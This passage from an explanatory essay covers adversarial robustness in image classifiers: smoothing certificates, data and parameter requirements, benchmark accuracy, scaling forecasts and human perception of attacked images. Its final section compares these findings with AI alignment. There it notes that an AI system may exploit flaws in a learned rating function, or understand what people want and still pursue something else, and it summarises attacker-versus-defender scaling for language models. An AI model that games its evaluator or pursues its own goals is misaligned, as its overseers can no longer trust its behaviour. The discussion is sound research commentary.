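If σ is 0.25 and the network labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat", then R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58, which is more than the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. Perturbing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. A shift of a given size pushes the most copies out of the "cat" region when the region has a flat boundary and the cloud moves directly towards it. Even in that case, "cat" keeps its majority until the shift reaches 0.58.

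Ford and colleagues used the same expression to show that a network's errors lie close to noisy images, whereas here it shows that the smoothed network's errors lie away from the clean image.

Smoothing doesn't make every network more robust. If the boundary is flat, as many noisy copies cross it from one side as from the other, so the majority vote gives the same answers as the original network. R is then just the image's original distance from the boundary. To get a large radius, engineers have to train the network to classify noisy images well, which pushes the boundary farther from the images.

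With σ at 0.25, this noise typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by 13.9, or 24 times the guaranteed distance. The guarantee also takes a lot of computation, because estimating p_A requires running the network repeatedly. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, they support a radius of only about 0.80 at 99.9% confidence.

A larger problem is that the guarantee works much better for Euclidean limits than for maximum-norm ones. A change of 8/255 to every value has a Euclidean length of 1.74. To guarantee robustness to it with the same noise, the network would have to misclassify fewer than two noisy copies in a trillion. More noise would increase the radius but make the pictures harder to recognise. Still, *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) credits smoothing with bringing guarantees to ImageNet networks, which other methods had been unable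 to handle.

### More data and more parameters

Learning to be robust can also take more training data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for two classes of points in d dimensions. Each class is a round cloud with normally distributed noise, one centred at θ and the other at −θ, where θ has length √d. When the noise's standard deviation is a small enough constant times the fourth root of d, one labelled example is enough for high ordinary accuracy. High accuracy under a maximum-norm attack can take about √d / log d times as many examples, whatever the learning method.

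A small calculation shows why robustness takes more examples. Suppose d is 3,072, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A learner estimates θ by reversing the sign of the examples from the second class and then averaging all the examples. With one example, it classifies about 98% of new points correctly, but only about 1% if an attacker can change each value by 0.5. With ten examples, it reaches about 93% under attack, and with 25 it reaches 99.9%. The errors in the learner's estimate mostly cancel on an ordinary point, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that exploits all of them at once.

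Some of the extra examples can be unlabelled. Wang and colleagues show that in this model, a number of unlabelled points proportional to √d can close the gap. But photographs don't form two round clouds as the model's data do, so the formula is a poor guide to how many unlabelled examples a real network needs.

Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness (2021) concerns the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n training labels, some of them noisy, more closely than the true pattern alone would allow. Then its output must somewhere have a slope of at least about

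√(nd / p).

About n parameters can be enough to fit the labels, but fitting them smoothly takes about n × d. The proof assumes that the data have the concentration property that the impossibility results rely on, and that the weights aren't extremely large.

For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, n × d is about 154 million. WideResNet-70-16, a network design common in this research, has 267 million parameters, so the law doesn't rule out a smooth fit, and too few parameters can't be the whole reason for its errors. The law also doesn't apply to a network that stops training before it memorises noisy labels, as Nakkiran's did. Even where the law does require a steep slope somewhere in input space, that slope may not be near a typical photograph.

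More training data and larger models both seem to improve robustness. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that a tenfold increase in training data lowered the success rate of attacks by about 3.2% on average, while a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by about 13.4%.

### Robust accuracy today

The table shows the most robust model Bunzel lists for each of four standard tests. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. I calculated the last column, the share of images that the model classifies correctly until someone attacks them.

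| Test and budget | Best ordinary model | Robust model, no attack | Robust model, under attack | Lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.28% | 18.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 99.5% | 95.51% | 87.28% | 8.2% |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm 8/255 | 96.08% | 75.13% | 44.78% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.80% | 62.12% | 16.7% |

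Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model exaggerates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the ordinary models often have better designs. Against ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, robust models lose an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The newest models in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison date from 2024.

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far more computing power could raise the CIFAR-10 figure. They trained networks of eight sizes on between 5 million and 100 million artificial images, which other models had generated, and fitted the loss under attack to

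A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink toward zero, leaving E. The fit also accounted for the quality of the artificial images, and it predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect images.

The team used the formula to choose a better balance of model size and data, and reached 73.71%, up from the earlier record of 71.07%. Their best model took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations to train. They estimated that matching people would take about 10^30, roughly a billion times as many, but they assumed that the training method stays the same and extrapolated very far beyond their experiments. The current leader, at 75.28%, is a network of the same design that was modified after training, so some progress doesn't require such a large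 increase in computation.

### Attacks that also change what people see

To find out why accuracy might level off, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. The team judged 727 invalid because too few of the four could confidently identify the original object. One attacked picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

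Assuming people would have classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%. That is close to the predicted ceiling, but the agreement may be partly luck because the study had only three human observers, all members of the research team. The images were also made to fool a network, so 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack aimed at them.

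The invalid images make 100% the wrong target for this test. An image that a person no longer recognises isn't an adversarial example, and a network that still gave it the old label would be failing to respond to a visible change. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, but the gap between them stays at about 17 points.

Larger perturbations can steer people more reliably. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo attacked adversarially trained networks with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 30 and showed the pictures to people for up to 0.8 seconds. Zack M. Davis's 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reports that the attacks also changed people's answers, while random perturbations of length 30 had no effect. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130, so 30 is fairly small by comparison.

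This doesn't make people as fragile as ordinary networks. Shamir and colleagues fooled an ordinary ImageNet network with perturbations of average length 0.149, about 200 times shorter. Bartoldson and colleagues add that people make mistakes on images generated with non-robust networks only if they have very little time to look.

### Whether robust networks categorise as people do

If an attack on a robust network also changes human answers, the network and the person must be using some of the same patterns. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of robust networks highlight parts of a picture that people recognise as important. When Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it towards a class, nearly all the results still looked like noise. But a network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced a few recognisable horses, dogs and deer, in the classes whose regions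 had the fewest dimensions.

Two systems can share some patterns and still draw different boundaries between classes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four robust ImageNet networks, searching the outputs of an image generator for pictures that one network confidently put in one class and another network in a different class. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 pictures in total.

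Each network matched between 48.6% and 51.3% of the human choices on pictures made so that it and another network would give opposite answers. The majority view of the other participants matched 85.0% to 86.8%. The networks' average had to be near 50%, because every human choice agreed with exactly one of the two networks. But the narrow range of scores also shows that none of the four networks was clearly more human-like than the others.

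A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. Their answers matched those of individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants matched each other 81.3% of the time. So robust networks share something with people, but give different answers on many pictures that people mostly agree on. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 models and also found only a weak overall link between robustness and similarity to human vision.

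Researchers' measure of robustness requires only the right label in a small ball around each natural photograph. Those balls make up a negligible part of input space, so two networks could both be perfectly robust by that measure and disagree about almost every other input. Matching human judgments on a wider range of pictures is a separate goal, and the evidence so far suggests that adversarial training only partly achieves it.

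### The analogy with AI alignment

Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem" for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. They argue that if a decade of work hasn't produced networks that classify correctly across exponentially many images, getting good behaviour across exponentially many images and texts may be even harder.

The analogy is strongest on testing. A network can pass every practical random test and still have an error close to every input. Davis argues that this matters even without a human attacker. If an AI system searches a huge number of plans for the one a learned function rates highest, it may settle on a plan that the function rates too highly.

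A system can easily behave well on exponentially many inputs if it learns the right rule. In Tanay and Griffin's half-noise images, the noise alone can take about 10^12041 forms at 256 brightness levels, and a simple linear classifier handles them because it ignores the noise. The number of inputs becomes an obstacle when a system learns a rule that resembles the right one only on the training data.

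Davis's essay recounts a 2018 disagreement about which of these to expect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, predicted that gradient descent would keep producing strange errors that a powerful intelligence could find, and that more computing power would not remove them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought adversarial training would probably work, given a large enough network and enough data. Davis sees the experiments of Gaziv and colleagues as evidence for Christiano's view. The forecast of Bartoldson and colleagues is less encouraging about the computing power needed, though part of the ceiling they predict may reflect invalid images.

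Adversarial training is also harder to apply outside vision. With images, trainers can assume that anything within a small distance of a cat photograph still shows a cat, so they don't need to label the altered images. Requests and plans have no such measure of distance, since adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction. According to a reply to Davis's essay, trainers would also have to specify what an adversary may do and get reliable judgements of unfamiliar situations from people, who may themselves be fooled by adversarial examples.

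Even perfect classification would leave part of the alignment problem unsolved, because a system can recognise what people want and still pursue something else. However, the defenders of a deployed system can do things that a classifier on a benchmark can't, such as refuse a suspicious request, limit repeated attempts or pass a decision to a person. A defence that removes most harmful inputs, but not all, could also delay an attacker who has to search by trial and error, though it might not improve robust accuracy.

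*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025) tested the comparison more directly, using language models to measure how much attackers and defenders each gain from more computing power. Attackers gained more against every model in the study, including those with adversarial training. But the trend across model sizes suggested that defenders might eventually gain the advantage with larger adversarially trained models.
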